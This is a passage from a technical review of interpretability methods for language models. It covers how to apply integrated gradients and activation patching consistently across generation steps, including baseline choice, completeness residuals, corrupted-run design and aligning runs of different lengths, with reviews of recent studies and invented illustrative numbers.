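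Most of that gain came from methods that replace whole sentences and measure the effect. For plain sentence replacement, average coverage across the four models rose from 0.23 to 0.43. For integrated gradients, it rose only from 0.419 to 0.445, and it fell slightly on two of the models. Coverage is also higher when credit is spread evenly over the relevant sentences, and CAGE tends to spread it evenly whether or not the model relied on them equally.

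The deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of attribution and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE's order did better in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets, one of multi-step questions and one in which the model had to repeat facts from a list. So direct attribution does seem to miss some of the prompt's influence, though the improvement is modest.

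Asking the span-level question can also capture some of this influence without a graph. If the target is all three numbers instead of only "6", then "4" and "5" get credit at the step where the model writes "20". But a span-level score credits the prompt for every word in the span, including words that don't matter to the final answer.

### What common tools compute by default

Captum, a widely used attribution library, answers the prompt-conditioned question when it runs integrated gradients on a language model. At each step, it holds the tokens generated so far fixed by appending them to both the prompt and the baseline, then drops them from the result. In Captum's tutorial, an 18-token prompt and a 15-token target produce a table with 15 rows and 18 columns, with no column for any generated token. Nguyen classifies Captum as a tool for the local question with the prefix eligible, but that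 description does not match Captum's source code.

Inseq, a toolkit for explaining generated text, does fit it. For models of this kind, it attributes each prediction by default to everything before it, including generated tokens. Running the same answer through both tools with their default settings will produce two heat maps that look similar but measure different things.

Methods also differ in which score they explain. Captum's integrated gradients always explains the log-probability. For methods that remove or replace parts of the prompt, Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* gives log-probability as the default and probability as an option. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, which explains the logit at each step.

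Captum's default baseline also differs from Nguyen's zero embeddings. Captum replaces each prompt token with token 0 in the vocabulary, which is often a special token for unknown words but is an exclamation mark in GPT-2. Captum also lets users leave out chosen tokens, such as the one that opens the text, which is worth doing given how much attribution the template tokens received in Nguyen's experiment.

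### Choosing one question for all steps

To compare steps, the analyst should write down the question before running anything, leaving only the step number to vary. One such question is "How much does each word of the prompt add to the log-probability of token $t$, given tokens 1 to $t-1$ as the model wrote them?" The analyst then uses the same score at every step, and the same rules for what is held fixed, what is eligible, how to treat template tokens and negative values, and how to build the baseline.

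The choice of question depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Question to use at every step |
|---|---|
| See which available words the model uses to predict the next one | Local next-token |
| Follow how much the prompt adds to what the model has already written | Prompt-conditioned |
| Find which parts of the prompt support a whole answer | Span-level, once for the answer |
| Trace a final answer back through earlier generated tokens | CAGE, with a check on altered prompts |

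The prompt-conditioned question, scored by log-probability, is probably the best default for following a model as it generates ordinary text. The raw logit is less suitable because a prompt word can raise the logits of all tokens equally and so receive attribution without affecting what the model writes. Log-probability and the difference between two logits both cancel such shifts. The logit difference is the better score when the choice is between the same two answers at every step.

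If the prefix matters too, the analyst can run the local question as a second series over all the steps and report it separately. Switching questions partway through an answer would make the attributions jump at that point, and the jump would be easy to mistake for a change in the model.

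## Setting the integrated gradients baseline as the context grows

An integrated gradients baseline needs a vector for every position in the input. Each generated token adds a position, so the analyst needs a rule for filling it. The usual choices respond differently to a new token:

| Baseline | What fills each position | What a new token changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros, which matches no token | Adds another zero vector |
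| Mean embedding | The average of all token embeddings in the vocabulary | Adds the same average again |
| Padding token | The token that fills up short texts when software processes several at once | Adds another padding token |
| Mask token | The token that hides words while models such as BERT learn to fill gaps | Adds another mask token |
| Sampled reference prompts | Tokens from other real prompts | Reveals one more token of each prompt, or adds padding |
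| Maximum-entropy reference | An input that makes the model's prediction roughly uniform | Requires a new search, which can change every position |

The mean embedding stays the same as the context grows only if the average is over the vocabulary. An average over the current input changes with every new token, as in the running-mean example.

### The same vector at every position

With zeros, a vocabulary mean, padding or masks, the baseline at old positions stays the same when the text grows. Whether its score stays the same depends on how the model represents position. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each embedding, so a repeated token gives a different input at each position. Llama and many other recent generators use rotary position embeddings, which change only the queries and keys. If every position holds the same vector, every position also has the same value vector $v$, and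 attention averages identical vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v = v$$

The attention weights sum to 1, so the result doesn't depend on the number of positions, and all positions stay identical through the whole model. The logit for "noir" is therefore the same with fifty padding tokens as with ten, up to rounding.

In Llama models, an all-zero baseline also gives every target the same score. The layers add no constants, so zeros at the input produce zeros in every layer and a logit of 0 for every token in the vocabulary. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the baseline log-probability is −11.8 for every target at every step. If the analyst instead keeps the opening token or the generated prefix at its real embedding, the baseline prediction depends on those tokens and can change with length.

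However, a baseline of zeros can make the numerical integration inaccurate. Each layer in these models first rescales its input vectors to a standard size, so a small move away from zero can restore much of the signal that the first layer receives. The score may then change sharply over a short stretch near the start of the path, where an evenly spaced sum has few points.

The padding token is a doubtful baseline for text generators. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that because training doesn't update the padding embedding, it could by chance be close to some words and far from others. Many generators have no padding token, so their software reuses the end-of-text token, which carries information because it separates documents in training.

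### Baseline scores at different lengths

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured how the score at the baseline varies with the length of the input:

| Baseline | 1 token | Up to 10 | Up to 25 | Up to 50 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

They do not name the model or task behind these scores. Their experiments use BERT and DistilBERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and BERT to find answers in a passage. The score at the mask baseline stays near zero from 25 tokens onwards, while the score at the padding baseline falls by half and then rises again. If the score at the real input were the same at 50 and 100 tokens, the change in the padding baseline's score would lower the total attribution by 0.43.

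The numbers do not apply to generators. BERT and DistilBERT use position vectors, and each position attends to the whole text, including later words. A model with rotary position embeddings should show no change with length if the baseline has the same vector at every position, whereas GPT-2 might. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest zeros or padding for generators without a mask token, but they did not test either on a generator. An analyst can repeat their measurement on any generator with one forward pass per length.

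### Why autoregressive models have no trained blank

A mask token makes a good baseline because the model learns in training that it stands for missing information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the baseline should be a state the model has learned to treat this way. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it, do not normally learn such a state. In next-token training, every earlier position holds a real token, so the model isn't trained to predict with one missing. Zeros and padding are therefore unfamiliar inputs, and the model's score at such a baseline reflects how it extrapolates.

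Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all, with the mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. It therefore learns what to predict when a position is blank, and Madsen and colleagues use the mask embedding as the integrated gradients baseline.

They say the model was trained on every state along the path from this baseline to the real input, but strictly it was trained only on the two ends. A point halfway between the mask embedding and the embedding of "dog" matches no token. Fine-tuning on masked text could give an existing autoregressive model a similar baseline, but Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from fine-tuning than from pretraining. The attributions would also describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

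Integrated gradients can still be useful without a trained blank baseline. Datta, Wang and colleagues report in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* that the method reliably captured the influence of individual examples in a prompt. Later examples generally scored higher, which agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients. But since every available baseline is somewhat arbitrary, a change in attribution between steps is more believable if it appears with two different baselines.

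### Sampled reference prompts

Expected gradients uses real text instead of a blank, and averages over many baselines:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Each sample consists of a reference prompt $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the line from $x'$ to the input. The attributions sum to the score at the input minus the average score at the references.

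The references must have as many positions as the input. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining how uncertain a language-model classifier is about medical questions, cuts longer reference prompts to the input's length and pads shorter ones. During generation, this rule would produce a different reference at every step. Suppose the prompt has 30 tokens and a reference prompt has 40. At the first step, the reference is that reference prompt's first 30 tokens. At the sixth it is the first 35, and from the twelfth step on it ends in padding. The prediction comes from the last position, so the baseline score would depend on where the reference prompt was cut off.

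Achara and colleagues show how much such preparation can alter a reference. They used four pairs of fictional medical questions, in which only one version of each pair included a decisive test result. The score, which lies between 0 and 1, was the gap between the classifier's upper and lower probabilities for an answer. In one pair, adding the test result reduced the gap by 0.479 when the model processed both versions normally. After they fitted the version without the result to the length of the other and aligned the shared text, the same comparison gave an increase of 0.003.

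Across the four pairs, preparation shifted the difference by 0.20 to 0.54. Text was not lined up in this way for the real medical questions, so the effect of plain cutting and padding could be larger or smaller. The integrated gradients attributions summed to the altered differences to within about 0.00001, so a completeness check would not have revealed the problem. Scoring the reference prompt before and after preparation does reveal it and takes only two forward passes.

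The choice of reference also determined how much attribution the test result received. In one case, the test result received 2% of the total magnitude when the references were ordinary training prompts, but 53% when the reference was the paired version. Tokens that were the same in both versions received zero attribution, which left more of the total for the test result.

For analysis across steps, it is safer to prepare the references once, at the length of the prompt, and use a separate rule for the generated positions. Other prompts of the same length can serve as references without being cut. Reusing the same references and values of $\alpha$ at every step also prevents new random samples from adding differences between steps.

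The method takes a lot of compute. Achara and colleagues used 512 samples per explanation on one model and 3,072 on another, where the rankings were too unstable with 1,024. With one explanation per token, a 100-token answer would need 100 times as many samples.

### A uniform prediction as the reference

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the reference by the model's output. They take "no information" to mean a maximum-entropy prediction, in which every answer is equally likely. Their method starts at the real input and changes it in small steps to bring the prediction closer to uniform, collecting gradients along the way. They tested it only on image classifiers.

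If a search could find a baseline input that makes a language model's prediction uniform, the baseline log-probability would be the same for every target at every step. But the search would find a different input each time, so the baseline vectors at old positions could change. The search may also stop before the prediction is uniform. Completeness then holds for the input it reached, so the analyst should record the score at that input, not the intended score. A raw logit could still change between steps, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the prediction uniform. In a Llama model, an all-zero baseline gives a uniform prediction without any search.

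A uniform prediction is also an odd way to represent missing information in text, since common words are more likely than rare ones even without context. Martino and Tschiatschek mention another option, a baseline at which two chosen answers are equally likely. With "Paris" and "Rome" as the answers, the baseline logit difference would be 0 at every step.

### A separate rule for generated positions

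When Nguyen held the prefix fixed, his zero baseline became a per-position baseline, with the real embeddings at the generated positions. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models. Its baseline masks the prompt and keeps the partly written text as it stands at that stage, so the attributions sum to the effect of inserting the prompt. For a model that writes from left to right, with log-probability as the score, the corresponding sum is

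$$\sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} \mathrm{IG}_i = \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the generated prefix and $x'$ is the blank prompt.

The procedure is:

1. Build the baseline for the prompt positions once, save it, and load the same values at every step. Template tokens that are not eligible keep their real embeddings.
2. At each step, append the real embeddings of the generated tokens. For the local next-token question, append one constant vector for each generated token instead.
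3. Use the same position numbers and attention mask for the input and the baseline. Some software hides padding tokens from attention automatically, which removes those positions instead of blanking them.
4. Record the score at the input, the score at the baseline, the sum of the attributions, and the completeness residual, which is the gap between that sum and the difference in scores.
5. Repeat the analysis with a second baseline for the prompt.

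For the French translation, the log might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Target | Score at input | Score at baseline | Difference | Sum of attributions | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chien | −0.08 | −6.21 | 6.13 | 6.05 | 0.08 |
| est | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| noir | −0.11 | −4.61 | 4.50 | 4.41 | 0.09 |

The score at the input barely changes, so nearly all the variation in the total comes from the baseline score. That variation is meaningful here because it reflects how much each prediction depends on the prompt. The model can predict "est" from "Le chien" alone, but it needs the prompt to predict "noir" after "Le chien est". A reader who doesn't see the baseline scores might mistake the low total at "est" for a failure to use the prompt.

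The residual for "est" is the smallest of the three, but it is nearly 30% of the score difference at that step. Nguyen avoids such inflated percentages by dividing the sum of the residuals over all target tokens by the sum of the score differences, which would give 2% here. This percentage summarizes a whole answer fairly, but judging a change between two steps requires the residual at each step.

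### Replacing one token at a time

Standard integrated gradients moves all the eligible tokens away from the baseline together, so the points on the path can represent sentences with a different meaning or none. Enguehard's alternative, Sequential Integrated Gradients, moves one token at a time and keeps the others at their real values. The baseline for token $i$ is the full text with only that token replaced, written $\bar{x}^i$, and completeness holds for each token separately:

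$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

where $j$ runs over the numbers in the token's embedding. Since the right-hand side contains only two scores, an analyst who needs one figure per token can skip the integral. One forward pass on the real text and one with the token replaced give the same figure without any integration error.

In the product example, this figure for the prompt token is 1 at every context length, so the new tokens don't dilute it. But Enguehard then divides all the attributions by the norm of the attribution vector. If this is the Euclidean norm, the result falls to 0.71 with two tokens and 0.5 with four. Comparisons between steps are better without this division.

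The effects of replacing tokens one at a time don't add up to the effect of replacing them all. With four tokens in the product, the separate effects sum to 4, while the score difference is 1. When either of two tokens is enough for the full score, each gets zero, so an answer that appears in both the prompt and the prefix can seem unimportant in both places.

Enguehard tested the method on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, using three sets of film reviews and three measures of quality. When both methods used a mask baseline, it beat standard integrated gradients in 23 of the 27 comparisons. The measures may favour it, because they are calculated by masking tokens and observing the prediction, which is close to what the method itself computes.

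For autoregressive models such as GPT-2, Enguehard proposes going through the tokens one by one, keeping previous tokens fixed and masking any future ones that already exist, though causal models don't need this masking. He did not test the proposal. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, nevertheless describes the method as computing attributions along GPT-2's generation path.

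Discretized Integrated Gradients is also designed to avoid meaningless points on the path, by using points close to the embeddings of real words. Sinha Roy and Kundu's version starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and searches for a word near each. The chosen words depend only on the token, its baseline and the vocabulary, so the path for a prompt token does not change as the text grows.

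The results are less accurate, though, with median completeness errors of 15% to 31% for their version and 30% to 110% for the original. Their version also used a mask baseline where the original used padding, so its better scores may not come from the path. In Enguehard's experiments, all with mask baselines, a straight line scored better than the original discretized method in 26 of 27 comparisons. A straight line with more points seems better for comparing steps.

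### Completeness errors and expert routing

Using more interpolation points does not always reduce the error in a mixture-of-experts model. The score can jump where the model switches a token from one expert to another along the path, and the gradients on either side don't include that jump. In an extreme case, if the score is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so the attributions sum to 0 instead of 1.

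The errors of 47% and 17% that Nguyen found on OLMoE at 200 points come from a test on 60 questions, which he also ran with fewer points:

| Integration points | Median residual, routing recomputed | Median residual, routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

A residual can exceed 100% when the sum overshoots the difference. Freezing the routing gave a smaller residual for all 60 questions at 50 points and for 57 of them at 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in pilot runs. The code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model, where integrated gradients is exact, so a bug is an unlikely explanation.

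To freeze the routing, the analyst records which experts the model selects at the real input and uses those same experts at every point on the path, while the weights that combine their outputs still vary. The baseline score must come from the same frozen model, because otherwise the two sides of the completeness equation would be computed from different functions. In token-choice routing, the experts recorded at old positions stay the same as the text grows, so this method also works across generation steps.

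Steerling-8B has no expert choices to recompute, and its residual mostly shrank as Nguyen added points, from 26% at 128 points to 18% at 256 in the base model. The instruction-tuned version still had a residual of 13% at 2,048 points.

A large residual does not necessarily make the ranking of tokens worse. Nguyen found only a weak relation between the two on OLMoE, with correlations of −0.26 in the removal test and −0.22 in the restoration test. Achara and colleagues found something similar in their constructed examples. When they used ordinary training prompts as references, more samples left the ranking almost unchanged (a median correlation of 0.995), although the attributions missed the score difference by a median of 0.07. With a zero baseline, the ranking was nearly as stable, but the median error was 0.64, possibly in part because of the sharp change near zero.

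Comparing steps usually depends on the attributions' values as well as their order. If a word's attribution rises from 1.2 at one step to 1.5 at the next, residuals of 0.3 at both steps are enough to make the rise doubtful. Small residuals don't prove the rise is real, because errors in individual tokens' attributions can cancel in the sum.

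## Building a corrupted run that stays comparable during generation

Activation patching during generation involves choosing how to alter the corrupted run's prompt and which text that run should continue with once the model starts writing.

### Noise and replaced tokens

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", for a single prediction. Gaussian noising adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, here "Eiffel Tower". Token replacement swaps the key tokens for the same number of similar ones, giving "The Colosseum is in".

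The choice between adding noise and replacing tokens can change where a model appears to retrieve facts. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject each way and restored five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was hardly visible with replaced tokens. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced tokens.

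They also tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". One attention head normally helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice. Under noise, its attention pattern largely disappeared, and patching it seemed to make the answer worse. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives another ordinary sentence whose answer is "John". The heads that copy the final name kept working as usual, with the names' roles swapped.

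Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any it was trained on. They recommend replacement, though they call their evidence tentative. Noise did not always give the sharper peak, since replacement gave a sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

Noise is useful for generation because it never changes the length of the prompt. But the analyst must draw it once and reuse it at every step, since a new draw would change the reference. Noise also gives no definite wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda took "Rome" from the replacement prompt to calculate the logit difference, but the text generated in a noised run might name any city or none.

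### Forced and free continuations

Suppose the clean run continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris, France". At the first step, the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the landmark. By the time the model predicts "France", the corrupted run also needs a city and a comma after "in". A forced continuation copies "Paris," from the clean run, while a free continuation uses whatever the model writes, here "Rome,".

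The following invented numbers show how much this matters. The score is the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy".

| Landmark in the prompt | City in the generated prefix | Score | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | Paris | 5 | Clean |
| Colosseum | Paris | 4.5 | Corrupted, forced continuation |
| Colosseum | Rome | −5 | Corrupted, free continuation |
| Eiffel Tower | Rome | −3.5 | Corrupted, only the generated city altered |

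In the forced continuation, "Paris" makes "France" easy to predict, so the corrupted run scores almost as high as the clean one. Suppose the gap at the first step, between "Paris" and "Rome", was 6 logits. Restoring the landmark's embeddings then has an effect of 6 logits at the first step but only 0.5 at "France", so the landmark seems to stop mattering. The recovery score is 100% at both steps because the landmark is the only difference between the runs.

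As with a fixed prefix in integrated gradients, the 0.5 measures only what the landmark adds once the text contains "Paris" and leaves out the landmark's role in producing "Paris".

In the free continuation, the gap at "France" is 10. Restoring the landmark's embeddings leaves "Rome" in the text and raises the score from −5 to −3.5, a recovery of 15%. Restoring the city's embedding instead raises it to 4.5, a recovery of 95%. At the first step, there was no generated city that could account for any of the gap, and the landmark accounted for all of it. Compared with that step, the landmark's effect now seems to have moved to the generated token.

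The free gap contains the forced gap. Writing $F$ for the score, $E$ and $C$ for the two landmarks, and $P$ and $R$ for the two cities:

$$\underbrace{F(E,P) - F(C,R)}_{10} = \underbrace{F(E,P) - F(C,P)}_{0.5} + \underbrace{F(C,P) - F(C,R)}_{9.5}$$

The free continuation therefore measures the landmark's total influence, including the part that passes through the generated city. Using the fourth row of the table as the intermediate run instead splits the same 10 into 8.5 for the city and 1.5 for the landmark. The two splits differ because the landmark matters more when the city in the text is "Rome" than when it is "Paris". An analyst needs both intermediate runs to see this interaction.

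A forced continuation also has a weakness that one would expect from Zhang and Nanda's argument against noise. "The Colosseum is in Paris" is false, and a model may process an obvious error differently from ordinary text. The log-probability that the corrupted run assigns to each supplied token can help detect this problem. If "Paris" is extremely unlikely after "The Colosseum is in", some of the later differences may come from the contradiction.

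### Sharing the prefix and altering one span

In a third design, shown in the fourth row of the table, the clean and corrupted runs share the prompt and all generated text up to a chosen step, where the analyst alters one span. Changing "Paris" to "Rome" lowers the score for "France" from 5 to −3.5, so the model's choice of country depends heavily on the city it has just written.

This design suits questions about how the model uses its own text. It keeps the difference between the runs small even late in an answer, whereas free continuations usually diverge more. It doesn't show where the altered words came from, so the landmark could still have caused "Paris" even when "Paris" has an effect of 8.5.

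To compare steps, the analyst should alter spans of the same kind at the same distance from the predicted token. In a list of landmarks, for example, the analyst could change the city in each sentence and measure the effect on the predicted country two tokens later. Changing only the first city and following its effect through the whole list would not give comparable steps, because the distance from the altered city and the amount of text after it would grow together. If several tokens separate the altered span from the target, the analyst must again choose whether to supply them or let the model write them.

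### Aligning runs of different lengths

To patch an activation at one position, the analyst needs a corresponding position in the other run. "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" may already have different numbers of tokens, depending on the model, and freely generated continuations soon differ in length and wording. The twelfth token may then be a city name in one run and a comma in the other.

The simplest solution is to use only corruptions that preserve length. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models answer correctly despite damaged prompts. They deleted words, replaced them with function words such as "the", shuffled letters within words, or inserted irrelevant sentences. For patching in pretrained models, they kept only the word replacements and letter shuffles, because patching requires matching tokens.

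Restoring the damaged positions had a larger effect than restoring the undamaged ones in early layers, but a smaller effect in later layers. In a ten-layer model that Garg and Beck trained, damaged positions had about 20 times the effect of undamaged ones at the first layer. By the late layers, nearly all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The test left out deletion, one of the two most harmful kinds of damage, so these results may not hold for it. Shuffling letters can change how a word splits into tokens, so an analyst who uses misspellings should check the token lengths.

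Another option is to keep the model from writing text of varying length. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied choices between a sooner reward and a larger, later one. They used a fixed prompt template and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that doesn't write out its reasoning first, so the positions they patched stayed stable. When they patched 71 prompt pairs, attention layers 21 and 24 and MLP layers 31 and 35 ranked highest. This setup gives a clean comparison, but only for one choice at a fixed point in a template. The model might use other components if it reasoned in text before choosing.

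If a section of the template varies in length, an analyst can pair positions by anchored linear interpolation. The anchors are tokens with the same role in both runs, such as the words just before and after the varying section. If they are at positions $a_0$ and $a_1$ in one run and $b_0$ and $b_1$ in the other, position $p$ in the first run corresponds to

$$q = b_0 + (p - a_0)\,\frac{b_1 - b_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

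With anchors at positions 10 and 20 in one run and 10 and 25 in the other, position 14 corresponds to position 16. This mapping matches tokens by distance rather than meaning, so position 14 could be a verb and position 16 a number, and patching one into the other would confound content with position. When the corresponding position $q$ is not a whole number, the analyst has to round it or average two activations, and the average may be a vector the model never produces. These problems make the anchors the safest places to patch.

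Padding makes the lengths equal by adding tokens. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) padded text from three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. They asked paired questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon, and let the models write their own reasoning and answers. They then padded the reasoning and the answers to equal lengths across each pair, standardised the closing phrases, and inserted a short phrase containing the answer at the same position in each reasoning text. They patched only this phrase and a few tokens just before the final answer, because most of the other reasoning tokens differed between the runs.

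In a worked example from the DeepSeek study, Zhang and colleagues patched the answer token in the inserted phrase and got a normalised effect of up to about 0.5. They describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer. But 0.5 puts the score halfway between the two runs, which would be a tie if their logit differences were equal and opposite. Zhang and colleagues also describe patching corrupted activations into the clean run in their method section, but the reverse in their results section. This matters because patching in different directions can identify different components, as the earlier "Nobel Peace" example showed.

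The effect at the reasoning token faded in the later layers, while an effect at the tokens just before the answer appeared at about the same depth. This suggests that attention in the middle layers carries the answer from the reasoning to the final position. There is reasonable evidence that the models can read an answer from their reasoning. It is less certain that they rely on it in the same way without the added phrase, because the phrase puts the answer in a convenient format. A version of the phrase whose format matched the final answer had a stronger effect, possibly because it made copying easier. Scoring both runs before and after padding and editing would show how much this preparation changed the answer.

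### Position-aware edge attribution patching

Even when every pair of runs is aligned, averaging over many examples requires knowing which positions correspond across them. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a schema, a list of labels for spans of text. In prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the label "Subject" can cover "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another.

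Their method extends attribution patching to the connections between components, called edges. Earlier automatic methods add up each edge's scores over all positions, so an edge with a score of 100 at one position and −99 at another appears almost useless. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small, on sentences that should end with the name of the person who receives something. They compared the top 1% of edges under different ways of combining scores across positions. Preventing opposite signs from cancelling changed 17.1% of those edges, and using the largest effect at any one position instead of the sum changed 17.5%. Applying the same method to different subsets of the data changed only about 4%, so chance variation explains little of these differences. Adding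 up scores over generation steps would probably cause the same problems.

Position-aware edge attribution patching, or PEAP, scores each edge separately at each position. This includes the edges through which an attention head carries information from an earlier position $t'$ to a later position $t$. For each of these, PEAP replaces one query, key or value with its corrupted version and calculates the head's new output $z^*_t$. It then estimates the effect on the score $M$ as

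$$\big(z^*_t - z_t\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_t} M$$

where $z_t$ is the head's clean output. If the replaced vector is a value, the attention weight $a_{tt'}$ doesn't change, so the head's output changes by $a_{tt'} W_O\,(v^*_{t'} - v_{t'})$, where $W_O$ is the matrix that converts the head's result into its contribution to the residual stream. Replacing a key or query changes the attention weights, which PEAP recalculates. As in other attribution patching, the final effect is still a linear estimate.

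PEAP adds up the edge scores within each labelled span, averages them over examples and builds a circuit from the highest-scoring edges. Haklay and colleagues tested each circuit by replacing the edges outside it and checking whether the model still predicted the same token. On the task of completing a year later than the starting year, position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on the name task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias test in Llama-3-8B.

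The labels affect the result. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced labels that worked about as well as human ones when it was told which tokens strongly affected the studied model's output. Without this information, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span, and the resulting small circuits were less faithful than those from a schema that separated the first two digits from the last two.

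A schema requires the spans to come in the same order in every example, so a generated answer with the result before the check can't share a schema with one where the check comes first. Schemas also don't align a clean run with a corrupted run of a different length, because the formula still subtracts activations at the same position in both runs.

For generated text, an analyst could use labels such as "landmark", "generated city" and "current sentence". The summed score for "current sentence" would cover more tokens at each step, so it could grow even if each token's effect stayed the same. Spans of fixed length avoid this problem, while reporting the average per token next to the sum only makes it visible. Adding scores within a span can also cause the cancellation that PEAP prevents between spans.

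### Comparing reasoning with a direct answer

Two studies avoid aligning the texts token by token. Their clean run contains written reasoning, and their corrupted run contains a direct answer. They patch activations from many positions in the reasoning into a single position in the answer.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short arithmetic problems. Each prompt contained one solved example, which included reasoning in the clean run but not in the corrupted run. Both examples ended in "The answer is", which gave the runs a common point for comparison. The researchers replaced one attention head's output just after that phrase with the same head's output at one reasoning token, and repeated this for every head and reasoning token.

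Patching single heads did not shift the output meaningfully. Grouping the reasoning tokens by part of speech and patching the three most influential heads from every group together moved the output distribution and the score for the correct answer towards those of the clean run. Activations from the reasoning for a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce it. So the effect seems to be partly specific to the problem and partly due to reasoning text in general.

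Other differences between the runs could also contribute. The solved example without reasoning came from a different problem, so the prompts differed in more than the presence of reasoning. The score is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor, which can be a different token in each run. Dura and colleagues measured only the first token of the answer.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched the whole residual stream instead of single heads. They copied the state at one reasoning token into the final position of a prompt that asked for a direct answer, then let the model continue. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of 1,319 arithmetic problems when answering directly and 84.6% with reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer.

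That figure makes patching look more reliable than it is, because a problem counts as a success if any one patch works. The researchers tried every reasoning token at about half the layers, so a 100-token solution in a 32-layer model gives at least 1,600 attempts. Individual patches worked 18% to 33% of the time on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same magnitude, only 20.7% of those patches still worked, so most of the successes depended on what the states contained.

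The reference makes it hard to tell what that content was. A patched state could carry part of the solution or just make the model start reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that states from verbs and names more often led the model to write out correct reasoning, while states from numbers and operators tended to produce short answers that were rarely right.

In Llama, the success rate fell from 33.6% for patches from the first quarter of the reasoning to 22.0% for patches from the last. Mehrafarin and colleagues take this to mean that information useful for solving the problem is concentrated early in the reasoning. However, early patches worked best when the model had room to write a long continuation, so they may have succeeded partly because the model restarted the reasoning. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

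### Comparing two samples from one prompt

When a model samples its tokens, the same prompt can lead to a correct answer in one run and an incorrect one in another. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) uses one of these runs as the reference for the other. Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with "Naypyidaw", which is correct, and sometimes with "Yangon". Of 61 prompts, each sampled 20 times, 27 produced at least two correct and at least two false answers.

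With this reference, the analyst doesn't have to write a corrupted prompt, and the model generated both texts. The activations at the prompt positions are identical, so the first difference between the runs is a generated token. Akarlar patched the residual stream at the position of the newest token, using the state from the same step in the other run, and then let the model continue. At later steps, the same position can hold words with different roles in the two runs, so the alignment is best right after they diverge.

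Patching a state from a false answer into a correct run produced a false answer in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. The reverse patch produced a correct answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that hallucinations are easier to induce than to correct.

He compared the reverse patch with three controls:

| What replaced the state in the false run | Correct answers | Trials |
|---|---|---|
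| State from a correct run of the same prompt | 33.3% | 24 |
| State from a correct run of another prompt | 12.5% | 48 |
| State from another false run of the same prompt | 12.5% | 24 |
| No patch, new sample from the prompt | 10.4% | 48 |

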